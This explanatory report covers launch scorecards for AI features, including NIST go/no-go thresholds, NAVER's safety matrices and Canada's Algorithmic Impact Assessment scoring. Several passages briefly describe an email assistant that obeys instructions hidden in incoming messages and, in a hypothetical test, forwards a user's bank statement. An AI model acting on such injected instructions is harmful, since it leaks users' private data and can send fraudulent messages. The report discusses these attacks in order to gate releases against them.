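# Launch Scorecards for AI Features: Deciding What to Release, What Needs Guardrails and What Must Wait

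## What a launch scorecard decides

A launch scorecard is a fixed set of questions, scores and blocking conditions that an organisation uses to decide whether and how to release an AI feature. An AI feature is a user-facing capability in a product, such as a chatbot on a shopping site or an automatic summary at the top of a document. A change to the model behind an existing product also counts, because it can change what users get even if the interface stays the same.

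A company that has built an assistant to read a user's inbox, draft replies and send them has three options. It can release the assistant to everyone with sending switched on. It can release it with guardrails, which are measures that lower the chance or size of harm while people use the feature. For example, the assistant might draft freely but send nothing until the user presses a button. Or the company can hold the assistant back, in which case it should name an exit condition, meaning what must be true before release. The team needs to be able to tell when the condition is met, so "no hidden instruction in an incoming message triggers a send in 1,000 attempts" is a better condition than "improve security".

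The go/no-go decision is the recorded choice among these options, and a release gate is a point the assistant cannot pass until it meets the stated conditions. Many organisations first assign a feature to a risk tier, which sets how much review and which guardrails it needs. A tool that only suggests subject lines might need a short checklist, while one that sends contracts unaided would need far more review. The company can also use a staged rollout, giving the assistant to a small group, say 1% of accounts, and widening access as evidence comes in. If problems appear, a rollback returns users to the previous version, though it cannot recall emails the assistant has already sent. Both measures depend on noticing problems quickly, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe methods for monitoring AI systems after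 deployment as still at an early stage.

Scorecards distinguish inherent risk from residual risk. The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Inherent risk is a feature's risk without its guardrails. For the email assistant, it includes sending a message to the wrong person, promising a customer a discount that does not exist, and obeying commands that an attacker has hidden in an incoming email (indirect prompt injection). Residual risk is what remains once the guardrails are in place and the team has tested them.

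An invented example shows why the testing matters. Suppose the assistant would misaddress one message in 2,000 without a guardrail. If users catch 80% of those errors at the confirmation button, one message in 10,000 is still misaddressed. If they soon press the button without reading and catch only 20%, the rate is one in 2,500, and the guardrail has done very little. NIST lists this habit of deferring to automated systems, called automation bias, among the risks of generative AI. The decision should be based on residual risk. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which matches a catalogue of security controls to NIST's recommendations, includes a control requiring an organisation to demonstrate that residual risk does not exceed its risk tolerance.

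### Why generative features are hard to gate

Conventional software tests assume that a given input produces one predictable output. Maiorano (2026) argues in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* that applications built on large language models break this assumption because their outputs vary and the models' behaviour changes over time.

*MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites earlier research showing that the variation persists even under settings that should remove it. Test scores can also stay the same when behaviour varies. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeatedly gave two small language models the same clinical tasks, with every input held constant, and compared the medical orders they filed. In 22 of 43 groups of runs that diverged, the benchmark gave the same failing verdict to materially different behaviour. Both models had fewer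 than ten billion parameters, so the rate may not carry over to large commercial systems, but the problem does. For example, two runs of the email assistant could both count as failures when one left out a greeting and the other sent a salary spreadsheet to a client.

For a feature that takes actions, such as sending email, a single run per test case is weak evidence. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, and inconsistency predicted failure. It was still unclear whether that pattern holds for agents with many different tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring separately whether an agent succeeds each time and whether it takes a similar path each time, partly because varying paths make compliance audits harder.

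Open-ended use is a separate difficulty because the team can test the email assistant on meeting requests and complaints, but customers will also use it for eviction notices, medical questions and messages to people in distress. Repeating the same meeting request test won't show how the assistant handles those uses. NIST warns that the variety of contexts complicates testing before deployment, and that laboratory results may not extrapolate to real conditions.

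An approval covers the version that the team tested. If the assistant runs on another company's model, its behaviour can shift when that company changes the model, even if the assistant's own code stays the same. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate relies partly on a language model to judge the answers. Because hosted models "change without notice", any change of judge or version voids the judge's validation, and the team must repeat it. It would be odd to apply a looser rule to the model inside the feature.

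### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can fail by letting through a feature that the organisation should have held or guarded (a mistaken release), or by delaying or restricting one that was safe enough (an unnecessary hold). Unnecessary holds are harder to see because people don't complain about an assistant they never got, but users still miss out on the benefits.

With the evidence fixed, a stricter rule reduces one error and increases the other. Suppose a sound version of the email assistant makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases and a faulty version in 5%, and the team cannot tell which version it has. It runs 100 independent test cases and releases the assistant if the number of serious mistakes stays within a limit. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each error:

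| Test cases | Mistakes allowed | Chance of holding the sound version | Chance of releasing the faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 63.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 3 | 1.8% | 25.8% |
| 400 | 9 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

In the rows with 100 cases, changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of zero mistakes would hold back the sound version nearly two times in three. Only the last row improves on both counts, because the team has four times as many test cases. Even that result depends on the test cases resembling real use, which is the weakest part of the calculation for an open-ended feature.

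Real gates are less reliable. Zeloni and colleagues simulated releases in which the new version was worse than the old one. With their recommended settings, the gate still promoted the new version in 22.2% to 35.1% of trials, against 29.3% to 41.8% for a simple comparison. The gate is designed to choose the cautious option when its calculation is uncertain, on the reasoning that an unnecessary manual review takes up a consultant's time, while an unnoticed regression leads to an incident in live use. That argument is weaker when the cautious option is a delay of months rather than a review that takes an afternoon.

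Better measuring tools help, as do more cases. Zeloni and colleagues compared two older OpenAI models on the same 1,200 answers, using each to judge whether an answer stuck to its source documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of good answers from bad, the cheaper model scored 0.603 and the stronger one 0.783. The cheaper judge's output was perfectly formatted, so a team could not have told from its appearance that the verdicts were barely better than guesses. The stronger judge's score still ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject area, so the gate requires a fresh check against human labels for each new client domain.

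### Combining the answers

A team needs a rule for turning its answers to the scorecard's questions into one decision. Published schemes use three rules, often in combination.

A matrix places the feature on two scales, such as how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and assigns an outcome to each cell. The South Korean internet company NAVER uses a two-by-two version for its AI services. A matrix is quick to read and easy to debate in a meeting, but every consideration has to fit into one of its two scales.

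A points total scores each answer, adds the scores and compares the sum with a cut-off. It can cover dozens of questions and rank features against each other, but strength in one area can offset failure in another.

A blocking criterion is a condition that stops a release whatever the other scores are. It suits harms that no amount of usefulness would offset.

A total score can let the email assistant pass despite a serious flaw that a blocking criterion would catch. Suppose a scorecard gives up to five points on each of four questions, and the passing total is 15. The assistant gets five for usefulness, five for the quality of its drafts and five for speed, but only one for resistance to hidden instructions, because a planted email caused it to forward a user's bank statement during testing. It passes with 16. A blocking criterion that no test message may cause the assistant to send private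 data would rightly stop its release.

Something similar happened in the system Maiorano studied, a marketing assistant used internally. Its gate set minimum levels on five measures, including task success, safety and the share of answers with the required sources, and promoted a build only if it met all five. Over 38 test runs, the gate rejected two builds outright. When Maiorano reran the decisions without the sources measure, the gate would have promoted both builds. This is one product at one company, but here a serious fault showed up on only one measure.

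Blocking criteria can also hold back sound features. If a scorecard has ten of them, and each wrongly fails a sound feature 5% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that a sound feature clears all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A long list of absolute conditions therefore produces unnecessary holds. Zeloni and colleagues limit theirs to a fixed set, including leaks of personal data and successful prompt injections. These block a release even if someone has mistakenly configured the measure as information only. For other measures, each project chooses whether a failure blocks the release, goes to a human reviewer or is only recorded. Missing evidence can never produce a pass. This rule is worth copying because a points total can otherwise make an unanswered question look like one with a harmless answer.

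### Setting the thresholds

All three rules need a line between acceptable and unacceptable. Action GV-1.3-002 in NIST's generative AI profile advises organisations to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and to review them as part of "go/no-go" approval for deployment. The thresholds should reflect the system's measured capabilities and risks. Related actions suggest factors for defining risk tiers, such as psychological effects on users and the possibility of malicious use, and call for a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk.

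The action does not require teams to set thresholds before testing, but there is a strong case for doing so. A team that counts three serious mistakes a week before launch will find reasons to accept three. If it changes the limit to fit the result, the error rates in the table above no longer apply, and the faulty version passes as often as the team wants it to. Zeloni and colleagues froze their scoring instructions before they scored any answer in the final test, and changed neither the instructions nor the thresholds afterwards. Their gate also stores thresholds as numbered versions, so an organisation can change how much risk it accepts between releases, but each change is recorded.

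Maiorano based thresholds on internal use before the study period. Ordinary builds had completed 92% to 95% of tasks, and the gate required 80%, which left room for harder tests. For the measure of sources, however, Maiorano also describes the threshold as calibrated to separate the two failed builds from normal variation. If those builds influenced the threshold, their rejection is weaker evidence that the gate works. A threshold that suits one product also may not suit another. The marketing assistant had to pass 95% of its safety tests, but an email assistant that met the same standard could still obey one hidden instruction in twenty, which would be far too many for a tool with access to private correspondence.

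NIST gives no numbers that would settle such cases. Use of the profile is voluntary, and organisations set their own risk tolerance, keep or revise their own risk tiers and choose which of the suggested actions apply to them. In its accompanying playbook, NIST advises them to define acceptable limits for system performance and to plan what to do when a system exceeds them. Two companies could therefore both follow GV-1.3-002 and reach opposite decisions about the same email assistant. Following the action makes a decision easier to inspect, but a company can satisfy it with a lax threshold as easily as with a strict one.

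The go/no-go action dates from 26 July 2024. In June 2026, NIST's web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed that edition of the profile and carried a notice that NIST was revising the parent framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the parent framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current term for AI in general. The 2024 profile takes its numbering and structure from the parent framework's categories, so GV-1.3-002 may need at least a new reference once NIST settles the final text.

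## NAVER's two-by-two matrix for releasing AI services

NIST leaves each organisation to decide what to do with a feature that looks risky. In 2024 NAVER, which runs a large search and shopping portal, published a matrix with a release decision in each of its four cells. Two years later it published a new matrix with prescribed safety work in each cell instead of a release decision.

### The 2024 matrix

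NAVER's (2024) AI Safety Framework divides AI risks into loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems severely disempowering humanity. NAVER planned to check its most capable models for this risk every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. The matrix deals only with misuse, which includes making biochemical weapons and any other use of a system against its original purpose.

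NAVER classifies AI systems by whether their purpose is general or special and whether their need for safety guardrails is low or high. The biochemical tool in the table is NAVER's own example, and the other three features are invented.

| Purpose | Need for guardrails | Decision | Example feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Low | Deploy, then monitor | A tool that summarises restaurant reviews |
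| General | High | Withhold until further safety measures are in place | An email assistant that sends messages without asking |
| Special | Low | Open to authorised users only | A tool for developing biochemical materials |
| Special | High | Do not deploy | A tool for redesigning pathogens that no known safeguard makes safe |

The email assistant belongs in the second row because hidden instructions in incoming messages pose a danger. NAVER's exit condition is that safeguards have "proven effective in mitigating risks", but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this.

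The last row looks like a permanent ban, but NAVER wrote in its June 2024 announcement that it would withhold any system needing extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risk. On that reading, even the pathogen tool could launch if safeguards improved. The team building it would want to know which reading applies before deciding whether to do more safety work or cancel the project.

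A larger problem is that NAVER published no test for telling a low need for guardrails from a high one, so two managers could rate the same email assistant differently. If the manager who sees a low need prevails, the assistant moves from "withhold" to "deploy, then monitor", and nothing in the framework would show that this was a mistake.

### An outside grade

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found a similar gap. They graded twelve AI companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and NAVER scored 50% on whether it had defined protocols for go/no-go decisions. They credited its clear matrices but wrote that the framework did not fully explain the basis for decisions or who makes them. A score of 50% means the approach is structured but has important gaps, and does not measure how often NAVER makes the right decision.

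NAVER's mark for go/no-go protocols was ordinary. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on this criterion and six scored 75%, making it the strongest part of decision-making across the group. NAVER did worse overall, scoring 10% against a median of 18%. It also scored 10% for its policy on stopping work when safeguards fall short. The reviewers acknowledged its commitment to withhold deployment, but found no precise threshold for doing so and no provision for halting development.

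NAVER scored 90% for board oversight because the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision under the framework. This seems to conflict with the complaint about who decides, but both are probably right, because a working group chooses which issues reach the board and the framework does not specify who approves the rest. A restaurant-review summariser, for example, would presumably not reach the board.

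These grades cover documents, so a company could score badly despite having careful unpublished procedures, or score well while ignoring its own framework. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process but didn't judge how well it was designed. Their criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and target catastrophic risks. A low mark is therefore weak evidence about how NAVER handles everyday features.

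### Version 2.0

NAVER (2026) published version 2.0 of its AI safety framework on 7 July 2026. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) described the change as an expansion from technical models to services and user experience. NAVER reasons that the same model can carry different risks in different services. A model that is harmless when it summarises restaurant reviews could do real damage when it sends email. Many services also now combine several models, some from other companies, and reviewing each model alone can miss problems that arise from the combination.

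Under the new framework, teams first work out who a service could harm and how. NAVER lists three groups to protect: users, other members of society, and the wider "AI service ecosystem". For each group, it considers life and physical safety, economic value, and unjust discrimination. For example, the email assistant could harm a user financially by leaking a bank statement, or harm other people financially if an attacker makes it send fraudulent invoices.

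The team then places the service in a new matrix:

| Domain | Impact or scope | Risk label | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special | High impact | High | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating safety afterwards |
| Special | Low impact | Notable | Set up safety measures in advance that reflect the risks of the domain |
| General | Broad scope | Notable | Set up safety measures in advance that reflect the variety of uses |
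| General | Narrow scope | Low | Set up safety measures that suit the service, then respond to problems and improve it after launch |

The special domain consists of areas that use "High-Impact AI" as defined in South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. This gives teams an external test. A loan-screening feature that counts as High-Impact AI under the Act is in the special domain, even if a product manager disagrees. The legal category differs from the "special purpose" category of 2024, which included the biochemical tool because of what people could make with it. The tool's place in the new matrix depends on whether the Act covers that use.

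In the general domain, the matrix fills only two cells, one for broad scope with high impact and one for narrow scope with low impact. Some features fit neither. An agent that only pays bills has a narrow scope, but a mistake could empty an account. It should get the stricter treatment, because NAVER's explanatory text calls for measures in advance when a general service has a high expected impact. A tool for rephrasing sentences has many uses but little impact in most of them, and the text does not make clear which cell it belongs in.

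NAVER applies the matrix through a company-wide process called CHEC 2.0, short for Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations. The original version, from 2022, dealt with ethics. The new one adds safety and runs from the planning of a service to evaluation after launch. Three layers of the company take part:

- The teams that build and run services carry out the framework.
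- The AI Safety Center, which NAVER set up in March 2026 within its Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer's organisation, guides and supports them, alongside a risk management working group.
- The board, through its risk management committee, oversees the system and makes final decisions.

This describes the division of work more fully than the 2024 framework did. It still does not specify who approves an ordinary launch or whether the AI Safety Center can stop one when a service team disagrees.

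### What the new matrix gains and loses

No cell of the new matrix contains the words "withhold" or "do not deploy". None limits a service to authorised users either, an option Anthropic used in 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The email assistant would have been held back under the 2024 matrix, but the 2026 matrix requires the team to set up safety measures before launching it.

That is an improvement for a team with a sound feature, because the team gets a list of work to do and is less likely to face an unnecessary hold over a model flaw that its service never exposes. The new framework also covers harms that involve no misuse, such as a shopping agent that gives some customers worse offers without good reason.

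Version 2.0 makes NAVER's release decisions harder to predict. The 2024 matrix showed which kinds of system NAVER had promised not to release. Version 2.0 lets a high-impact service in the special domain launch after an impact assessment, but does not state what result would prevent the launch. It also has no counterpart to the quarterly checks for loss of control.

NAVER can still hold a service back. The framework requires a safety evaluation, which the company uses to decide whether the service "meets our safety standards". If a service that fails has to wait, this evaluation could make up for the two missing cells. But the framework doesn't define the standards or specify what happens when a service fails, and the same passage allows for further evaluation and improvement after launch. A team under pressure could read that as permission to launch first and fix the problem later. Adding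 a sentence that bars release until a service passes every standard would rule out that reading.

### What a single cell can hide

Both versions share a weakness that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described in a 2008 critique of risk matrices. Cox examined the common kind, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Suppose a company draws the line between low and high likelihood at a 10% chance of an incident per year, and the line between low and high severity at a loss of $1 million. It then rates three features:

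| Feature | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 | Low likelihood, high severity |
| B | 9% | $50 million | $4.5 million | Low likelihood, high severity |
| C | 11% | $1.1 million | $121,000 | High likelihood, high severity |

Features A and B share a cell, although B's expected loss is 2,250 times that of A. The matrix also rates C above B, although B's expected loss is 37 times that of C. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of such a reversal, with two fuel-leak hazards. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

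The ranking gets worse when common harms are mild and severe harms are rare. Putting the risks in random order would then rank them more accurately than the matrix does, as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains in its account of Cox's paper. Suppose likelihood and severity are scored from 0 to 1, each scale is split at 0.5, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A feature scoring 0.6 and 0.15 lands in a middle cell with a risk of 0.09, while one scoring 0.4 and 0.35 lands in the lowest cell with a risk of 0.14. Under these assumptions, any feature in a middle cell has a lower risk than any feature in the lowest cell, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. Many AI features have roughly this profile. An email assistant, for example, might write a clumsy sentence every day and leak a bank statement once a year.

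NAVER's matrix also crowds different risks into the same cell, though this arithmetic doesn't carry over directly because NAVER's axes are not likelihood and severity. A chatbot that suggests recipes for any occasion and an assistant that can send email on any subject could both count as general services with a broad scope, and so get the same label and the same instruction. Because the 2026 matrix has no axis for likelihood, a harm that might happen once in ten years can end up in the same cell as one that happens every week.

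One remedy is to use numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* favours quantitative methods, including a tool based on attack trees, which break an attack into steps. Canada's federal government uses a points total, which at least allows finer distinctions than four cells. But nobody has reliable probabilities for a feature that has never been used, and a guess of 9% can look far more certain than it is.

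The better defence of a coarse matrix is that it can route work without ranking risks precisely. Cox proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top class to be larger than every risk in the bottom class. The dollar example comes close enough, since anything in its lowest cell has an expected loss below $100,000 and anything in its highest cell has one of at least $100,000. A company could sensibly give the first group a short review and the second a long one. The serious errors involve the two mixed cells, where A and B sit, so features there need a closer look before anyone decides how much review they get.

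This defence suits NAVER's 2026 matrix better than its 2024 one. A feature placed in the wrong cell got the wrong release decision under the 2024 matrix, but under the 2026 matrix it gets too much or too little preparation. The safety evaluation can still catch the mistake, provided that a failed evaluation stops the launch.

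## Canada's points-based impact assessment

Canada's federal government rates the risk of automated systems with a points total instead of a matrix. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production. The points from the answers place the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require more review and more human involvement.

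The assessment applies to government systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person gets a work permit. A company selling the email assistant to the public would not have to complete one. The scheme is useful here because its scoring formula is public and departments publish their completed forms, so anyone can recompute a score and see how close it came to a different level.

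The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems in the directive's scope even if they only assist an officer who makes the final decision. This is sensible because automation bias can lead officers to approve a system's output without properly checking it.

### From answers to a level

In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, risk questions add to a raw impact score and mitigation questions to a separate mitigation score. The current version, last modified in May 2026, has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in the 2024 edition.

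| Area | Maximum in 2024 | Maximum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **126** | **169** |
| Consultations | 2 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 44 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **46** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Compare the mitigation score with 80% of its maximum. A system now needs 62 of 77 points to reach that mark, and in 2024 it needed 37 of 46.
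2. If the mitigation score reaches the mark, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, leave the raw score as it is.
3. Divide the result by the maximum raw score. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

The published ranges leave small gaps, so a score of 25.4% has no level until someone rounds it.

The raw score roughly measures inherent risk. The score after the deduction is a much poorer measure of residual risk, because the deduction is the same whether the guardrails remove most of the danger or hardly any. Departments also earn many of the mitigation points for having a process, regardless of what it finds. On the 2024 form, a department earned two points for documented procedures to test its data for bias, and it would have kept those points even if the tests had found serious bias.

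A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a guardrail it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, since a team that does not know whether its system draws on several data sources avoids the points that a "yes" would add to the risk score, which were four in the older form. The release gate that Zeloni and colleagues designed has a better rule, under which missing evidence can never produce a pass.

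Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before production, when they check that the answers describe the system they built. They must also update it when the system's functions or scope change.

### What each level requires

Appendix C of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the requirements for each level. In the text that followed the April 2023 amendments, the main ones were:

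| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
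| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. From Level II up, a department also had to explain individual decisions that denied someone a benefit or service.

Officials who reviewed the Directive in 2024 thought the requirements for the lower levels were too light. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed notice at every level and, at Levels I and II, approval by an assistant deputy minister, a senior official one rank below the deputy head. It also proposed that people take part in quality assurance for systems at those two levels and be able to override them. The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025 after this review. According to *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments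 strengthened transparency, testing and monitoring, and the accountability of senior officials. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting NIST's guidance to Canadian rules.

Peer review is the main outside check on a department's own scoring. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause until the department resolves it. The guide suggests one to three months for a review, and the department must publish the review or a summary before the system goes into production.

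The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although it must check for conflicts of interest. It can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. A "major issue" often means the system needs substantial changes before launch, but the guide leaves the decision to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program.

Departments score their own systems, and those scored at Level I need no peer review. A department that underrates a system enough to place it in Level I therefore avoids the review that would have caught the mistake.

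### A benefits backlog that scored 30 points

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine learning model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, staff must recalculate what the claimant should have received. About 300,000 such cases have come in each year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic.

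The model works on older claims that have ended or gone dormant. It predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the claims with no predicted change, which frees officers to work on the others. Its raw score came from four areas:

| Area | Points | Answers that added points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), personal information used in decisions about the same people (2), four other answers (1 each) |
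| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2), seven ratings at the lowest score (1 each) |
| Project | 2 | Services would be late or inefficient without the system |
| Decision | 1 | The decision concerns social assistance |

The system scored 30 out of 126 risk points, or 23.8%, which put it at Level I. Its mitigation score was 29 out of 46, or 63%, below the 37 points needed for the deduction. Missing the deduction made no difference, because there is no level below Level I. Three more risk points would have raised the score to 26.2%, which is Level II, and required an outside expert and a notice to claimants.

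The department's rating of "little to no impact" on claimants' economic interests deserved a second look, because the accuracy figure supporting it is ambiguous. The department reported that the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims whose benefits would not change. This could mean that nine in ten of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, and one in ten is mislabelled. It could also mean that the model finds nine in ten of the unchanged claims, which leaves open how many people it wrongly denies a recalculation. The department itself said the worst case would be the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed a higher benefit.

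The department reported two safeguards against that mistake. Staff would check a random sample of the claims with no predicted change, and an officer would recalculate any claim whose claimant asked about it. But Level I required no notice, so a claimant would have had little reason to ask.

Two other answers contradict each other. The department said that the system connects to other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that its information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other system, which earned one mitigation point. Correcting either answer would have left the system at Level I, but a peer reviewer should have noticed the conflict. The department also used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify its ratings for the duration and reversibility of effects, for rights, and for equality and privacy. That paragraph describes the model's benefits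 but does not explain why harm would be small.

The release may still have been the right decision, because a backlog also hurts people who are owed money, and the model may have helped them sooner. Oddly, the form counts that benefit as a risk, since the department received two points for answering that services would suffer without the system. This makes some sense, because a department that depends on a system will find it hard to switch off. But scoring need this way is a poor guide to release, because a feature that people badly need gets a higher risk score than one nobody would miss.

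### One point can change the level

Suppose a department builds a system that decides which small businesses get a grant. Its raw score is 72 out of 126, and the team is considering another mitigation measure worth one point.

| | 36 mitigation points | 37 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum | 78.3% | 80.4% |
| Deduction from the raw score | 0 | 10.8 |
| Final score | 72 | 61.2 |
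| Share of 126 | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| Impact level | III | II |

The extra point lowers the system from Level III to Level II. At Level II, the 2023 requirements don't call for a human to make the final decision on each grant or for the deputy head to approve the system. The point could come from consulting colleagues in other parts of government or from presenting the project to an architecture review board, neither of which makes the system less likely to reject a deserving business. Each was worth one point in the Employment Insurance form.

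Mitigation work therefore lowers the risk score only once a team reaches 37 mitigation points. Raising the mitigation score from 20 to 36 brings no reduction, and raising it from 37 to 46 brings no further reduction. For the grant system, moving from 36 to 37 takes 10.8 points off the risk score. A team just below the threshold has a strong reason to look for the easiest point to gain, even if a more demanding measure worth the same would protect people better.

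The deduction changes the level only for some raw scores. Leaving aside borderline cases that depend on rounding, those are:

- 33 to 37, where a system drops from Level II to Level I
- 65 to 74, where it drops from Level III to Level II
- 96 to 111, where it drops from Level IV to Level III

Together these make up 31 of the 127 possible scores. A system that scores 113 or above stays at Level IV however many mitigation points it has.

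Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023) reported a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for one of its systems. If the maximum scores were the same as in 2024, the system fell two points short of the deduction. The deduction would have lowered its score from 41.3% to 35.1%, leaving it at Level II. Neither this system nor the Employment Insurance model reached the 80% mark, so these two assessments provide no evidence that departments seek extra points to reach it, though two assessments are too few to settle the question.

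The larger 2026 questionnaire has the same abrupt threshold. A system with 96 of 169 risk points would drop from Level III to Level II if its mitigation score rose from 61 to 62.

Requiring a high mark denies the deduction to teams that have made only a token effort. A sliding deduction could keep some of that discipline without the jump. If each of the 46 mitigation points earned an equal share of the 15% deduction, one more point would lower the grant system's score by about 0.23. Systems near a boundary could still change level, but one easy measure would rarely be enough to move them. A simpler fix would be to base the human decision and the senior approval on the raw score, and let the deduction reduce only the lighter requirements. A department would then keep its strongest safeguards until it had shown that the others worked.

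The total can also dilute a very serious harm. A system with all 42 impact points and no others would score 33.3% in the 2024 version, which is only Level II, and 30.8% in the current version. No real system would score this way, since one that could ruin lives would almost certainly also get points for its data and the type of decision. But the calculation shows that impact points alone cannot raise a system above Level II. The points scheme has no blocking criterion, which would prevent this dilution.

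The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a separate list of unacceptable uses. Its examples included taking police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, and inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight. Under such a list, a department could not make a banned use acceptable by earning mitigation points elsewhere.

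### What reviews found

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies counted only five assessments published since the Directive took effect in April 2019. They attributed the low number partly to the rule that only systems developed or bought after April 2020 needed an assessment, and partly to the pandemic, which had diverted departments' staff. They also thought many institutions might not know about the Directive. All three worked on the Secretariat's data and AI policy team, and their report gave the team's position, not the government's official view.

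The Directive allows for penalties, but the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it. Bitar and colleagues also found that departments did not have to publish anything about their peer reviews, and that the rules set no deadline for publishing assessments, so a department could release one long after its system had started making decisions. The April 2023 amendments required departments to publish assessments and information about their peer reviews before a system goes into production.

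More assessments were published after that, but their quality remained uneven. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. The count alone does not show whether compliance was good or bad, because it leaves out how many systems should have been assessed. Writing for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, Kaye warned that self-assessment scores can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread the results, especially if the tool comes with little guidance.

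Benoit Deshaies, who directed the Secretariat's work on responsible data and AI, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Departments did not have to work with the Secretariat's team, though Deshaies thought the results were more robust when they did. Early assessments had often come from IT departments, whose staff might know little about law or the social effects of a decision. Deshaies and Dawn Hall, an adviser on the same team, recommended bringing in lawyers and specialists in the relevant field. This is a reasonable way to reduce honest mistakes, but it does less to stop a team that wants a low score, because the team still chooses the answers.

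To "increase and verify" compliance, the 2024 review proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before the system went into production, send the Secretariat a summary of how it met the Directive's requirements. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Making a named senior official accountable for a careless form may matter more than rewording the questions, though an official with a deadline to meet is hardly an independent check.

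The review also proposed adding a rating of the harm to people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks. The Employment Insurance form had mentioned this danger but rated it as minor. Another proposed change was to ask whether the line of business serves vulnerable populations, instead of whether clients are "particularly vulnerable". The department had answered "no" to the older question for people claiming unemployment benefits, which would be harder to defend under the new wording.

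The questionnaire in use in 2026 has 14 more risk questions than the 2024 version and assigns points to system details for the first time. More specific questions are harder to interpret in a department's favour, but they also make scores from different years hard to compare. The Employment Insurance model's 30 points would be 17.8% of the new maximum, but that percentage is of little use because the department would also have to answer the new questions.

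Publishing the forms has been useful even where the scores are doubtful. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the assessment process, told Kaye that the immigration department's release of a supporting analysis for one triage tool was a welcome change. The analysis helped Tao and other lawyers learn that travel history and country of origin affected how the department sorted applicants, which they could not have learned from a score of 52 alone.

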